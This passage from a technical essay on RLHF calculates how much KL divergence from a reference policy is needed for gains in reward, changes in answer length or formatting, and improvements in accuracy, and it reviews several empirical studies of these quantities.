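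In KL-penalised training with coefficient $\beta$, the optimum is the tilt with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Since $g/\sigma^2 = \lambda$ at the tilt, training that reached this optimum would stop where KL rises by $1/\beta$ nats per additional point of score. With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat, that is 10 nats per point. The total gain is then $\sigma^2/\beta$, so doubling the spread quadruples the gain when $\beta$ is fixed, but only doubles it when the KL budget is fixed. Two experiments that compare the same pair of features can therefore give different estimates of how much spread matters if one fixes the penalty and the other fixes the KL.

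The square-root limit also gives a quick check on a finished run. The policy in the previous section that used 12.7 nats per response could have raised its score by at most 5.0 spreads. If the score rose by 2.5 spreads, 3.1 nats would have been enough, and the other 9.6 did not raise the average score. A gain above the limit means that the KL estimate is too low, $\sigma$ is wrong, or the score has a heavy upper tail.

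### The square root in reinforcement learning

The square-root pattern appeared in training runs before anyone had derived it for tuned policies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used a KL penalty of only 0.001 points per nat, which they thought might be unnecessary, and KL typically stayed under 100 nats. For much of training, the score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and policies of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines when they shared a judge. The pattern was less clean for the smaller models, and some of their runs became unstable and ended early. The proxy-reward curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published later that year also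 start out roughly linear in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

Bai and colleagues explained the straight line with a series expansion. When the policy moves a small distance $\delta$ from the reference, KL grows as $\delta^2$, because it has its minimum of zero at the reference. The score grows as $\delta$, because the reference policy has not been optimised for it and so there is no reason for the score to be at a maximum there. The score therefore grows as the square root of KL. They took the straight line as a sign that changes to the policy stay small for most of training.

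With bell-curve scores, the tilt follows the square-root law exactly at any KL, so a straight line of score against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ doesn't show that the change was small. It doesn't show that training was efficient either, because a run in which only a quarter of the KL helps the score also gives a straight line, with half the slope. Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the score for a given KL. An upper bound of that form exists, but its slope is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, which has to be calculated from the reference policy's spread and can't be read off the training curve.

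*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of spread more directly. For small changes, the tilt moves any feature by its within-prompt covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. If the judge gives $p$ points per unit of a feature that is unrelated to the rest of the score, the covariance is $p\sigma^2$. A feature with three times the spread of another therefore moves nine times as far at the same $p$.

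The researchers retrained a judge to reward headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of external resources more or less. In 54 runs, they then continued training 1.7-billion-parameter policies against the altered judges and an unaltered control. Forecasts fixed in advance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they agreed across starting policies. With a coefficient fitted for each feature, the covariances explained 82 percent of the movement in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. The analysis excluded two of the eight altered judges, under a rule set beforehand, because the policies' answers grew uncontrollably long.

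The size of the movement fitted the theory less well. The early response did not depend on $\beta$, and the later response levelled off at about half of what $1/\beta$ implies. After one increase in the judge's reward, training behaved as if the penalty were roughly 0.003 to 0.007 larger than its setting, which was usually 0.005. Covariances are therefore a good guide to which features will move most, but how far they move has to be calculated from a measured KL rather than from $\beta$.

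### When the tails are lighter or heavier

The formula for the KL needed assumes a normal distribution, but some quantities of interest are far from normally distributed. The table gives the minimum KL needed for a given gain when the reference policy's scores follow a uniform distribution, a normal distribution, or an exponential distribution with its long tail toward high scores. All three distributions have the same spread.

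| Gain in spreads | Even, between end points | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 | impossible | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | impossible | 8.00 | 2.39 |

For small gains the spread nearly settles the price. Beyond about one spread, the shape of the upper tail matters as much.

A score with a maximum must flatten as KL grows. Beirami and colleagues show that with the earlier judge, which passes half of the reference policy's answers, the win rate of best-of-n stops at 75 percent, because a policy that always passes still ties with half of the reference answers. Win rate flattens even when the underlying score has no maximum. Without ties, best-of-n beats a reference response with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 94 percent at n = 16. A published curve of win rate against KL can therefore flatten while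 the underlying score still grows with the square root of KL.

Even when a score has a maximum, the limit can be too low if the standard deviation is used as $\sigma$. In the earlier example with a pass rate of 1 percent, the standard deviation is 0.1. At 0.27 nats the formula gives a limit of 7 percentage points, but best-of-16 gains 14. The limit fails because rare successes make the upper tail heavy relative to the standard deviation. Mroueh uses the standard fact that any score confined to a range of width $b$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $b/2$. That gives a valid but rather loose limit of 37 points here.

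A tighter one comes from an inequality that *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) takes from earlier work by Talebi and Maillard. For scores between 0 and $b$,

$$g \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\,K} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,bK.$$

This uses the actual variance and allows 26 points in the example. The first term is the familiar square root, and the second accounts for rare high scores.

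Scores without a maximum can have heavy tails too. Mroueh treats a class called sub-gamma, in which a second parameter $c$ describes how slowly the tail falls away, and proves that

$$g \le \sigma\sqrt{2K} + cK.$$

The linear term overtakes the square root once $K$ exceeds $2\sigma^2/c^2$. The exponential distribution belongs to this class. With a spread of 1, a gain $g$ requires exactly $g - \ln(1+g)$ nats, so the KL grows at a rate of $g/(1+g)$ nats per unit of gain. That rate starts at zero, as for a bell curve, but never rises above one. Large gains therefore require far less KL than $g^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the tail is heavier still, so that the average of $e^{tr}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, the proof gives no limit on the gain.

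Samples from the reference policy can replace the assumption about shape, at least for moderate KL. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses for each test prompt, reweighted each pool by $e^{\lambda r}$, and computed the KL and mean reward of the reweighted pool. Varying $\lambda$ traces the curve of mean reward against KL, whatever the shape of the tails within the sample. The pool can't represent a KL above $\ln 8192$, or 9.0 nats, which it reaches when one response carries all the weight. The estimates become unreliable well below that limit, when a handful of responses carry most of the weight.

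## Pricing a change in length or formatting

If tuning doubles the length of a model's answers, that change alone sets a minimum for the tuned policy's total KL from the reference policy. We can calculate this minimum by sampling responses to each prompt from both policies, recording their lengths, and computing the KL between the two length distributions. The same method works for any feature that a script can read from a response, such as the number of headings or the presence of bold text.

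### Splitting KL by a feature

Let $f(y)$ be the feature's value in response $y$, for example its length in tokens, and let $\pi(f)$ be the probability that the policy gives a response with that value. A response's probability is the probability of its feature value times its probability among the responses that share that value:

$$\pi(y) = \pi(f(y))\;\pi(y \mid f(y)).$$

The reference policy's probabilities factor in the same way. The logarithm turns each product into a sum, so averaging the log ratio over the tuned policy's responses gives

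$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(f)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f)\big) + \sum_f \pi(f)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid f)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid f)\big).$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The feature KL, before the plus sign, compares how often the two policies give each value. The sum after the plus sign is the average KL among responses with the same value. Neither term can be negative, so the total KL is at least as large as the feature KL.

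A policy can reach this lower bound by changing how often it produces each length while choosing among answers of the same length exactly as the reference policy does. The minimum KL needed for a given change, such as doubling the average length, is therefore the smallest feature KL of any length distribution that produces that change.

If the policy from the earlier sections that used 12.7 nats per response has a feature KL of 1.5 nats for length, the other 11.2 nats come from changes in which answers it gives among those of equal length. These changes include better content, but also tone, formatting and drift that the judge never rewarded. The 1.5 nats don't necessarily reflect padding, since a more complete answer may also be longer.

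*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) makes the same split for entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's responses are. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, total entropy averaged 40.5 nats per answer on maths problems and 454 on stories. If a policy draws one response from the reference policy and then always repeats it, its average KL equals this entropy. Because the researchers stopped every answer at 4,000 tokens, the entropy of length alone can't exceed ln 4000, or 8.3 nats. Fixing a story's length at one typical value therefore takes far less KL than fixing its words.

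Feature KLs cannot be summed when features overlap. Suppose long answers always contain bold text, short ones never do, and tuning raises the share of long answers from 30 to 90 percent. The feature KL is 0.79 nats for length alone, for bold text alone, and for the two together. The floor for several features at once is the KL of their combination, treated as a single feature.

Estimating a feature KL takes some care, because there are only so many samples per prompt. The simplest method sorts lengths into a few bins and compares the shares. Chance differences between the two samples inflate the estimate by roughly

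$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

nats on average, with $k$ bins, $n$ tuned responses and $m$ reference responses. With four bins, 100 responses from each policy add about 0.03 nats and 16 responses add 0.19, which would swamp a small change. A bin that holds tuned answers but no reference answers makes the estimate infinite, and merging it with a neighbour solves the problem. Merging bins can only lower the true feature KL, so the result is still a floor.

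Two length bins are often enough. If they are split at the reference policy's median length for the prompt, a tuned policy that exceeds that median 90% of the time has a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats from the reference.

### Three assumed distributions of length

Suppose a model has the same small chance of stopping after every token. Its lengths then follow an exponential distribution, or strictly the whole-number version of one, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. Multiplying the mean by $m$ is then a gain of $m-1$ spreads, which by the previous section's result for exponential scores requires at least

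$$m - 1 - \ln m$$

nats, which is 0.09 for answers half as long again and 0.31 for a doubling.

Lengths might instead be log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Call the standard deviation of the logarithm the log-spread, $s$. At $s = 0.4$, about two thirds of answers fall between 0.67 and 1.49 times the median. Multiplying every length by $m$ slides the bell curve along by $\ln m$, at a KL of

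$$\frac{(\ln m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Doubling the median length this way takes 1.5 nats. A policy could double only the median with 0.92 nats, by making half its answers longer than twice the old median and keeping the relative probabilities within each half unchanged, but its answer lengths would then form two clusters.

If lengths are normally distributed, the $g^2/(2\sigma^2)$ formula from the previous section applies. With a standard deviation of 35 percent of the mean, doubling the mean length raises it by 2.86 standard deviations and takes 4.1 nats of KL.

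| Length multiplied by | Exponential | Log-normal, log-spread 0.4 | Bell curve, spread 35% of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3.8 | 16 |

Under all three assumptions, a 10 percent increase in length adds almost no KL divergence. Their estimates for a doubling differ by a factor of 13, mainly because the exponential distribution has almost three times the relative spread of the bell curve. So the claim that length can be changed with little KL divergence is an empirical claim about how much length varies among a model's answers to the same prompt.

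If a model occasionally fails to stop, raising its average length can take less KL than any of these figures suggest. Suppose answers to a prompt average 200 tokens, except for one in a thousand that runs to a limit of 4,000. Raising the share of runaway answers to 5.5 percent doubles the mean and takes only 0.17 nats, while the typical answer doesn't change. Under a log-normal distribution with no length limit, a given increase in the mean can take arbitrarily little KL if it comes from sufficiently long and rare answers, so the log-normal column gives the KL needed to raise the median instead. If a study reports only a rise in mean length, readers can't tell whether the typical answer got longer or more answers failed to stop.

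### How much length varies in practice

People who build servers for language models have measured answer length more thoroughly than people who study reward models, because an answer of unpredictable length delays the requests queued behind it. The table below uses their measurements to calculate the KL divergence of a change in length. It assumes log-normal lengths in every row, so differences between rows come only from the measured spread.

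*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on maths, coding, long documents and chat. Depending on the model and the task, the lengths of a typical prompt's answers deviated from their median by an average of 11.5 to 18.2 percent, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 to 23 percent if the lengths are normally distributed. *Beyond Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt 20 times but used only three chat prompts per model. The largest sample comes from *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts. The first row uses the CASTILLO figures from Perez-Ramirez and colleagues (2025).

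| Measurement | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Nats for 1.5 times the length | Nats for twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez-Ramirez and colleagues, 13 open models | 0.07 to 0.45 | 17 to 0.45 | 49 to 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, two models | 0.14 to 0.23 | 4.0 to 1.6 | 12 to 4.7 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B, chat | 0.10 to 0.35 | 8.3 to 0.71 | 24 to 2.1 |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, chat | 0.22 to 0.47 | 1.7 to 0.41 | 5.1 to 1.2 |
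| Zheng and colleagues, chat | 1.09 on average | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Doubling the length of an answer thus takes between a third of a nat and about 50 nats. The low figure is as small as anyone has claimed, but at the high figure a policy limited to 10 nats couldn't double the length.

Two of these studies disagree widely about chat, even though both took their prompts from the same public collection of conversations. Several differences in method probably contribute. Wang and colleagues put a fixed system prompt before every question, and in a separate test on 500 coding problems they found that it usually shortened the answers and often made their lengths less variable. They also report the typical prompt and measure the average deviation from the median, which a few enormous answers barely affect. Zheng and colleagues average the standard deviation over all prompts, which is very sensitive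 to enormous answers, and their description of the sample does not name the model. Measuring the spread again is safest for any particular model and system prompt.

The KL needed also depends on the shape of the length distribution. Zheng and colleagues fitted standard curves to each prompt's 100 lengths and applied a conventional test of fit. The exponential passed for 10.7 percent of prompts, the log-normal for 60.3 percent, and the log-t, which resembles the log-normal but has a heavier tail, for 93.1 percent. So the exponential formula is convenient but usually wrong, and the log-normal probably overestimates the KL needed for large increases in length.

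Repeated sampling can bound the KL divergence needed for a large increase in length without assuming a shape for the length distribution. Wang and colleagues also ran selected prompts 100 times each. In the six examples they highlight, the longest answer was 2 to 4 times the median length. Always answering at a length that the reference policy reaches once in 100 draws requires a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Doubling the length on prompts like these therefore requires no more than about 4.6 nats, even where a bell curve fitted to the middle of the distribution would give more than 10.

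The KL needed to change length also depends on the reference policy. Cheng and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions, using 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The tuned versions generally wrote longer answers. Their answer lengths also varied less in maths and coding, although tuning could make length less predictable in story writing. If a round of tuning narrows the spread of lengths, the same proportional increase in length takes more KL in the next round.

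A length limit that cuts off most answers makes their lengths look nearly constant, so a narrow measured spread isn't always real. On reasoning problems, Li and colleagues found standard deviations in length below 20 percent of the mean for both models, partly because many answers looped until they hit the limit.

### Formatting as a yes-or-no feature

An answer either contains bold text or doesn't, so the earlier formula for pass/fail scores gives the feature KL if we replace the pass rate with the share of answers that contain bold text. Raising that share to 90 percent takes 0.79 nats if it starts at 30 percent, compared with 3.8 nats if it starts at 1 percent.

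Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased a judge by adding to its training data a small number of comparisons in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the other answer was the same text without it. These made up 0.7 percent of the training data for bold and 1.4 percent for lists. The resulting judge preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 83 percent of the time and the version with a list 80 percent of the time.

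They then used this judge for best-of-n with Llama-3-8B-it, an instruction-tuned model. As the number of draws grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. The feature KLs for those changes are 0.017 and 0.011 nats. Even best-of-2 can have a KL of up to 0.19 nats, so nearly all of the KL came from changes other than the presence of bold text or lists. Best-of-n with a biased judge is evidently a weak way to add formatting, because the judge still scored content and best-of-n can only select from the answers the model samples.

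Training moved the rates much further. Zhang and colleagues started from a different 8-billion-parameter model, which used bold text in only 0.37 percent of its answers and lists in 27 percent. They trained it with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to pairs of better and worse answers. Offline DPO uses one fixed set of pairs, while iterative DPO keeps collecting new pairs from the current policy. The nats in this table are calculated from their rates.

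| Training | Bold text after | Nats for bold | Lists after | Nats for lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 0.06 | 44.8% | 0.07 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 0.93 | 55.6% | 0.18 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 0.74 | 46.9% | 0.09 |

Iterative DPO raised both features by 26 to 29 percentage points, but the increase in bold text took five times as much KL because the starting model almost never used bold. For a feature this rare, the $g^2/(2\sigma^2)$ formula is inaccurate. It gives 9.5 nats, about ten times the correct figure.

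Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing format is usually easier than improving quality. Consistent with this, every formatting change in the table took less than one nat of KL. But they did not measure how much KL a gain in quality takes, which a comparison would also need. Over the same iterative training, the model's win rate on a public benchmark that corrects for length rose from 10.2 to 33.1 percent. That rise could reflect better content, but it could also reflect formatting, because the benchmark's judge was a version of GPT-4, and in a separate test GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the bold version of otherwise identical answers.

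### Why pooling prompts gives the wrong price

The rates above are averages over many prompts, which makes the estimated KL costs too low. As with the spread of a score, pooling prompts includes differences between them that no policy can exploit.

Suppose half the prompts are factual, with bold text in 2 percent of answers, and half ask for instructions, with bold text in 58 percent. The pooled rate is 30 percent, and raising it to 90 percent takes a pooled KL divergence of 0.79 nats. If KL is instead calculated for each prompt and averaged, the the smallest increase that reaches 90 percent overall puts bold text in 80 percent of factual answers and nearly all instructional answers. This takes 2.65 nats on each factual prompt and 0.52 on each instructional prompt, an average of 1.59, or twice the pooled figure.

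The error can be far larger for length. Wang and colleagues tested how well a single constant predicts the length of an answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B on chat, the constant differed from a prompt's median length by 265 tokens on average, while repeated answers to the same prompt deviated from their own median by only 56. Since the bell-curve estimate of KL is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, using 265 instead of 56 would underestimate the KL of added length by a factor of about 22. On maths problems, where answers to different questions have more similar lengths, the same mistake would underestimate it by a factor of only about three.

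Pooling can also hide a change altogether. If tuning raises the share of answers with lists from 20 to 80 percent on half the prompts and lowers it from 80 to 20 percent on the other half, the pooled rate is 50 percent before and after. The pooled feature KL is then zero, even though the policy's KL on every prompt is at least 0.83 nats.

Averaging distributions over prompts can reduce the KL between them but never increase it. A feature KL computed from pooled data is therefore a valid lower bound on the average KL a finished run has used, though it may be a very low one. Pooling is a bigger problem when predicting how much KL a future change will need, because the prediction will be too low. Computing the feature KL for each prompt and then averaging the results avoids this problem.

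### What counting changed tokens can show

People often use a different kind of evidence to argue that changing style takes little KL. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token, and checked how the base model ranked each chosen token. The base model ranked the same token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Tokens outside the top three were mostly openings, connectives and disclaimers, such as "Thank" and "However". Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The KL at each position also tended to fall as the answer went on.

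Newer work has also found changes in few places, though not always changes of style. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on maths by reinforcement learning with models trained to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation shifted many words with no bearing on the task. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how far a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's next-token probabilities moved on competition maths. They barely moved at more than 83 percent of positions under one training method, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98 percent under another.

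These counts do not measure KL, which also depends on how much each token contributes. If 8 percent of the tokens in a 400-token answer are outside the base model's top three, there are 32 of them. They would contribute about 3 nats in total at 0.1 nats each, and 64 at 2 nats each.

A token's rank is a poor guide to how much its position contributes to the KL. If the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.99, the token's rank hasn't changed, but the position contributes at least 1.1 nats. When a token rises from fourth place at 0.20 to first place at 0.30, the position may contribute only 0.03 nats. Lin and colleagues also followed only the single answer made of the chat model's most likely tokens, whereas KL is an average over all the answers the model might give.

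*What Broke & Why* (2026) comes closer to KL by measuring how much each token's log probability changed. On maths problems, the 5 percent of tokens that changed most accounted for 49.9 percent of the total change, and the top 10 percent for 70.3 percent. The change was also generally larger where the model had been more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.95. These are absolute changes in the log probability of the token that appeared, so they aren't KL, but they show that a small share of tokens can account for much of the change in a model. If those tokens are mostly stylistic, style may have used a large part of the KL.

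An approximation from Entesari and colleagues helps explain why probabilities change most at positions where the next token is undecided. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. For small changes, the KL at one position is about half the variance of the change in logits, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 therefore contributes about 0.03 nats. If the token has probability 0.99, the same change contributes only about 0.001 nats, because the token was already almost certain. Whether to begin a list or add another paragraph is often undecided, so a small change in logits there can change how an answer looks.

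Tiny changes spread over many positions can also matter, and counting changed tokens misses them. Suppose the model with a constant chance of stopping has a 1 in 400 chance at each token. Tuning that lowers this to 1 in 800 doubles the average length, for a total KL of 0.31 nats. Each position contributes less than 0.0004 nats, and the most likely next token need not change anywhere.

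## Pricing a gain in quality

The method for calculating the KL cost of a change in length also works for quality, as long as someone can tell good answers from bad ones. Questions with a right answer are the simplest case, because correctness is a yes-or-no feature of a response, like the use of bold text.

### Questions with a right answer

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The always-correct policy with the lowest KL drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. Each correct response becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the log ratio is the same for every response the policy gives, and the KL is

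$$\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

This KL is 0.69 nats if the reference policy is right half the time, 2.3 if it is right one time in ten, and 6.9 if it is right one time in a thousand. Drawing responses until one meets a threshold, as described earlier, produces exactly this policy and takes $1/p$ draws on average. Going from one in ten to one in a thousand therefore multiplies the computing by 100 but the KL only by three.

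For smaller gains, the earlier pass/fail formula gives the minimum KL required. Raising accuracy from 10 to 90 percent takes 1.76 nats, and removing the remaining errors takes another 0.54.

| Starting accuracy | Nats for 10 more points | Nats to reach 90% | Nats to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.76 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
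| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

A gain of ten points in accuracy takes the least KL near the middle of the range. The KL for each further unit of accuracy equals the increase so far in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the new accuracy. Log-odds change slowly around 50 percent and fast near 0 and 100.

These KL figures apply to whatever the checker tests, which may be less than real competence. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so making it always pick the right letter takes 1.39 nats. The model may produce sound reasoning that leads to that letter much less often, and making it always do so would take more nats.

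### Splitting KL by correctness

An always-correct policy can use far more KL than $\ln(1/p)$, because it can also change which correct answers it gives. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of change. Write $\pi^+$ for the policy's distribution over correct responses and $\pi^-$ for its distribution over wrong ones. Then

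$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\,\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\,\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is the chain-rule split with correctness as the feature. The bracketed term is the KL needed for the gain in accuracy. The rest is KL from shifting probability among correct answers and among wrong ones, which doesn't affect accuracy.

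The researchers tested their ideas on a small artificial problem with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct, and a starting policy trained to choose a correct action about 10 percent of the time. Moving from there to always choosing correctly requires a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats. If the 12 correct actions were equally likely, settling on just one of them would add ln 12, or 2.5 nats, without improving accuracy. At about 96 percent accuracy, training with standard KL penalties had changed the mix of correct actions more than the researchers' own method, which penalises only changes to that mix.

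The paper's penalty and main formula both use the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), which weights the changes among correct answers by $p$ instead of $q$. Going from 1 to 90 percent correct takes 2.2 nats in this direction, compared with 3.8 in the direction used above. An always-correct policy has an infinite KL(reference ‖ policy), because it never gives the wrong answers that the reference policy sometimes gives. The $\ln(1/p)$ figure therefore holds only for KL(policy ‖ reference), which the paper calls reverse KL.

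A change in style can appear in any part of the split. A policy that adds headings to its correct solutions changes the distribution among correct answers. But if correct solutions were already longer than wrong ones, raising accuracy also makes the average answer longer, and the bracket includes that lengthening.

With a reward of one point for a correct answer and a penalty of $\beta$ per nat, the optimum is the exponential tilt, which leaves both mixes unchanged. The paper proves that it sets

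$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

A correctness reward would use KL only to raise accuracy if the network could represent every distribution, but real networks can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that within any restricted set of policies, the best is the one with the lowest KL to the exact optimum. That policy may well include changes in wording that the gain in accuracy didn't require.

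### Why one average price misleads

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly half the time and a hard question 1 percent of the time. Making it always correct takes 0.69 nats on the easy question and 4.6 on the hard one, an average of 2.65. Calculating from the average accuracy of 25.5 percent instead would give only 1.37.

Now suppose the target is an average accuracy of 50 percent. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of both questions minimizes the average KL divergence, since $\beta$ is the same for both. Adding 2.3 raises accuracy to 91 percent on the easy question, with a KL divergence of 0.39 nats, and to 9 percent on the hard one, with 0.12 nats. The average is 0.26 nats. Raising only the hard question, to 50 percent, would also reach the target, but the average would be 0.81 nats.

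Raising average accuracy from 50 to 95 percent takes another 2.0 nats on average, mostly on the hard question. Each point of average accuracy in this range takes about four times as much KL as before. A benchmark score can therefore rise quickly at low KL because the model is becoming reliable on questions it already sometimes answered correctly. The KL per point during that early rise gives little indication of how much KL the remaining questions will take.

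In models of the training process, the outcome also depends on the starting accuracy. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training on right-or-wrong rewards as repeated additions to each prompt's log-odds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows that the success rate under GRPO converges to a value that depends on the KL penalty and the reference policy's success rate.

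The choice of objective can change how KL is distributed across prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses a reward for getting at least one of $k$ attempts right. At the optimum, the effective penalty on each prompt is $\beta / \left(k(1-q)^{k-1}\right)$, where $q$ is the prompt's final success rate per attempt. With $k = 8$, this penalty is 16 times as strong as $\beta$ when $q$ is 50 percent, and about a sixth as strong when $q$ is 5 percent. Compared with an ordinary correctness reward, this objective uses less KL on easy prompts and more on hard ones.

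The KL divergence needed for a gain in quality is also hardest to estimate on hard prompts. In the plasticity experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave no correct answer in 16 percent of its batches of eight responses to maths problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model in 3 percent, even though the researchers had already removed problems on which the reference policy failed all eight attempts. Eight failures are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any accuracy up to 31 percent. Always answering correctly therefore takes at least 1.2 nats, but the failures set no upper limit.

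### Answers that people have to rate

Essays and advice have no answer key, so we have to estimate the KL divergence needed for a gain in quality from how much a gold score or human rating varies among the reference policy's responses to one prompt. If ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the earlier formula $g^2/(2\sigma^2)$ gives 0.5 nats for a gain of one point.

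Rating errors make this figure too low. When raters are as likely to overrate as to underrate, their errors cancel out in the mean gain but still widen the spread of the ratings. Suppose real quality has a spread of 0.6 points and the errors have a spread of 0.8. The ratings then have a spread of 1.0, since variances add and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Raising real quality by one point takes $1/(2 \times 0.36)$, or 1.39 nats, nearly three times the 0.5 nats calculated from the spread of the ratings.

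The remedy is to have two people rate each response independently. When their errors are unrelated, the covariance of their ratings within a prompt estimates the variance of real quality. Errors they share stay in the estimate, so if both overrate long answers, differences in length are counted as differences in quality. A gold reward model gives a response the same score every time, so the second rating has to come from a different evaluator.

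*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* makes such a comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 240 responses to 60 chat prompts for correctness and instruction following, and the researchers compared its ratings with an 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores. Leaving out ties, the two evaluators agreed on which of two responses to the same prompt was better 74.8 percent of the time. For normally distributed scores, that implies a correlation of about 0.70. If both evaluators are equally reliable, about 70 percent of the variance in either one's scores is real, and a gain in quality takes 1.4 times as much KL as it appears to. The confidence interval for this factor runs from 1.2 to 2.0. The correction is probably still too small, because leaving out ties removes the closest comparisons, and because the responses apparently came from several models, whose answers probably differ more in quality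 than repeated answers from one model do.

Noise also makes selection less efficient. With the spreads above, keeping the best-rated of 16 answers takes 1.84 nats and seems to gain 1.77 points, but fresh ratings of the winners would show a gain of only 0.64. Optimising real quality directly would take 0.56 nats to achieve that smaller gain. A limited supply of preference data also restricts how well learned judges can rate quality.

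### Evidence from models trained to reason

In several experiments on mathematical reasoning, large gains in accuracy came with changes that look small, which seems to contradict the claim that improving quality requires a large KL divergence.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested whether the few positions where training had changed a 32-billion-parameter model's predictions could account for its better results. The base model wrote answers to AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 short-answer problems. Wherever the next-token distributions of the base and trained models differed by more than a threshold, the trained model chose the token. On the 2024 problems, changing an average of 38 tokens per answer, under 4 percent of the text, raised accuracy from 8 to over 25 percent, matching a model trained by a method called SimpleRL. Matching a stronger model trained by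 DAPO, which has no KL penalty, took 280 changed tokens, or 7.8 percent, and raised accuracy above 44 percent. In the reverse test, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers undid its gain.

These experiments give a lower bound on the KL. The team measured differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The KL at any position is at least $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9, times this divergence. The threshold was 0.03, so each position that the trained model took over contributed at least 0.087 nats. There were 75 such positions per answer, including those where both models picked the same token, so the mixture's KL was at least 6.5 nats. The last column of the table gives the least KL needed for the same gain in accuracy. This is a low estimate because it is calculated from pooled accuracy.

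| Problems and training | Accuracy of the mixture | Positions taken over | Nats used, at least | Pooled minimum for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8% to over 25% | 75 | 6.5 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8% to over 44% | 410 | 95 | 0.46 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5% to over 14% | 26 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% to over 33% | 326 | 94 | 0.39 |

The changes were sparse but used a lot of KL. Pooling can't explain a gap this large. Ninety-five nats would be enough to make a policy always correct on a problem that the base model solves once in $10^{41}$ attempts.

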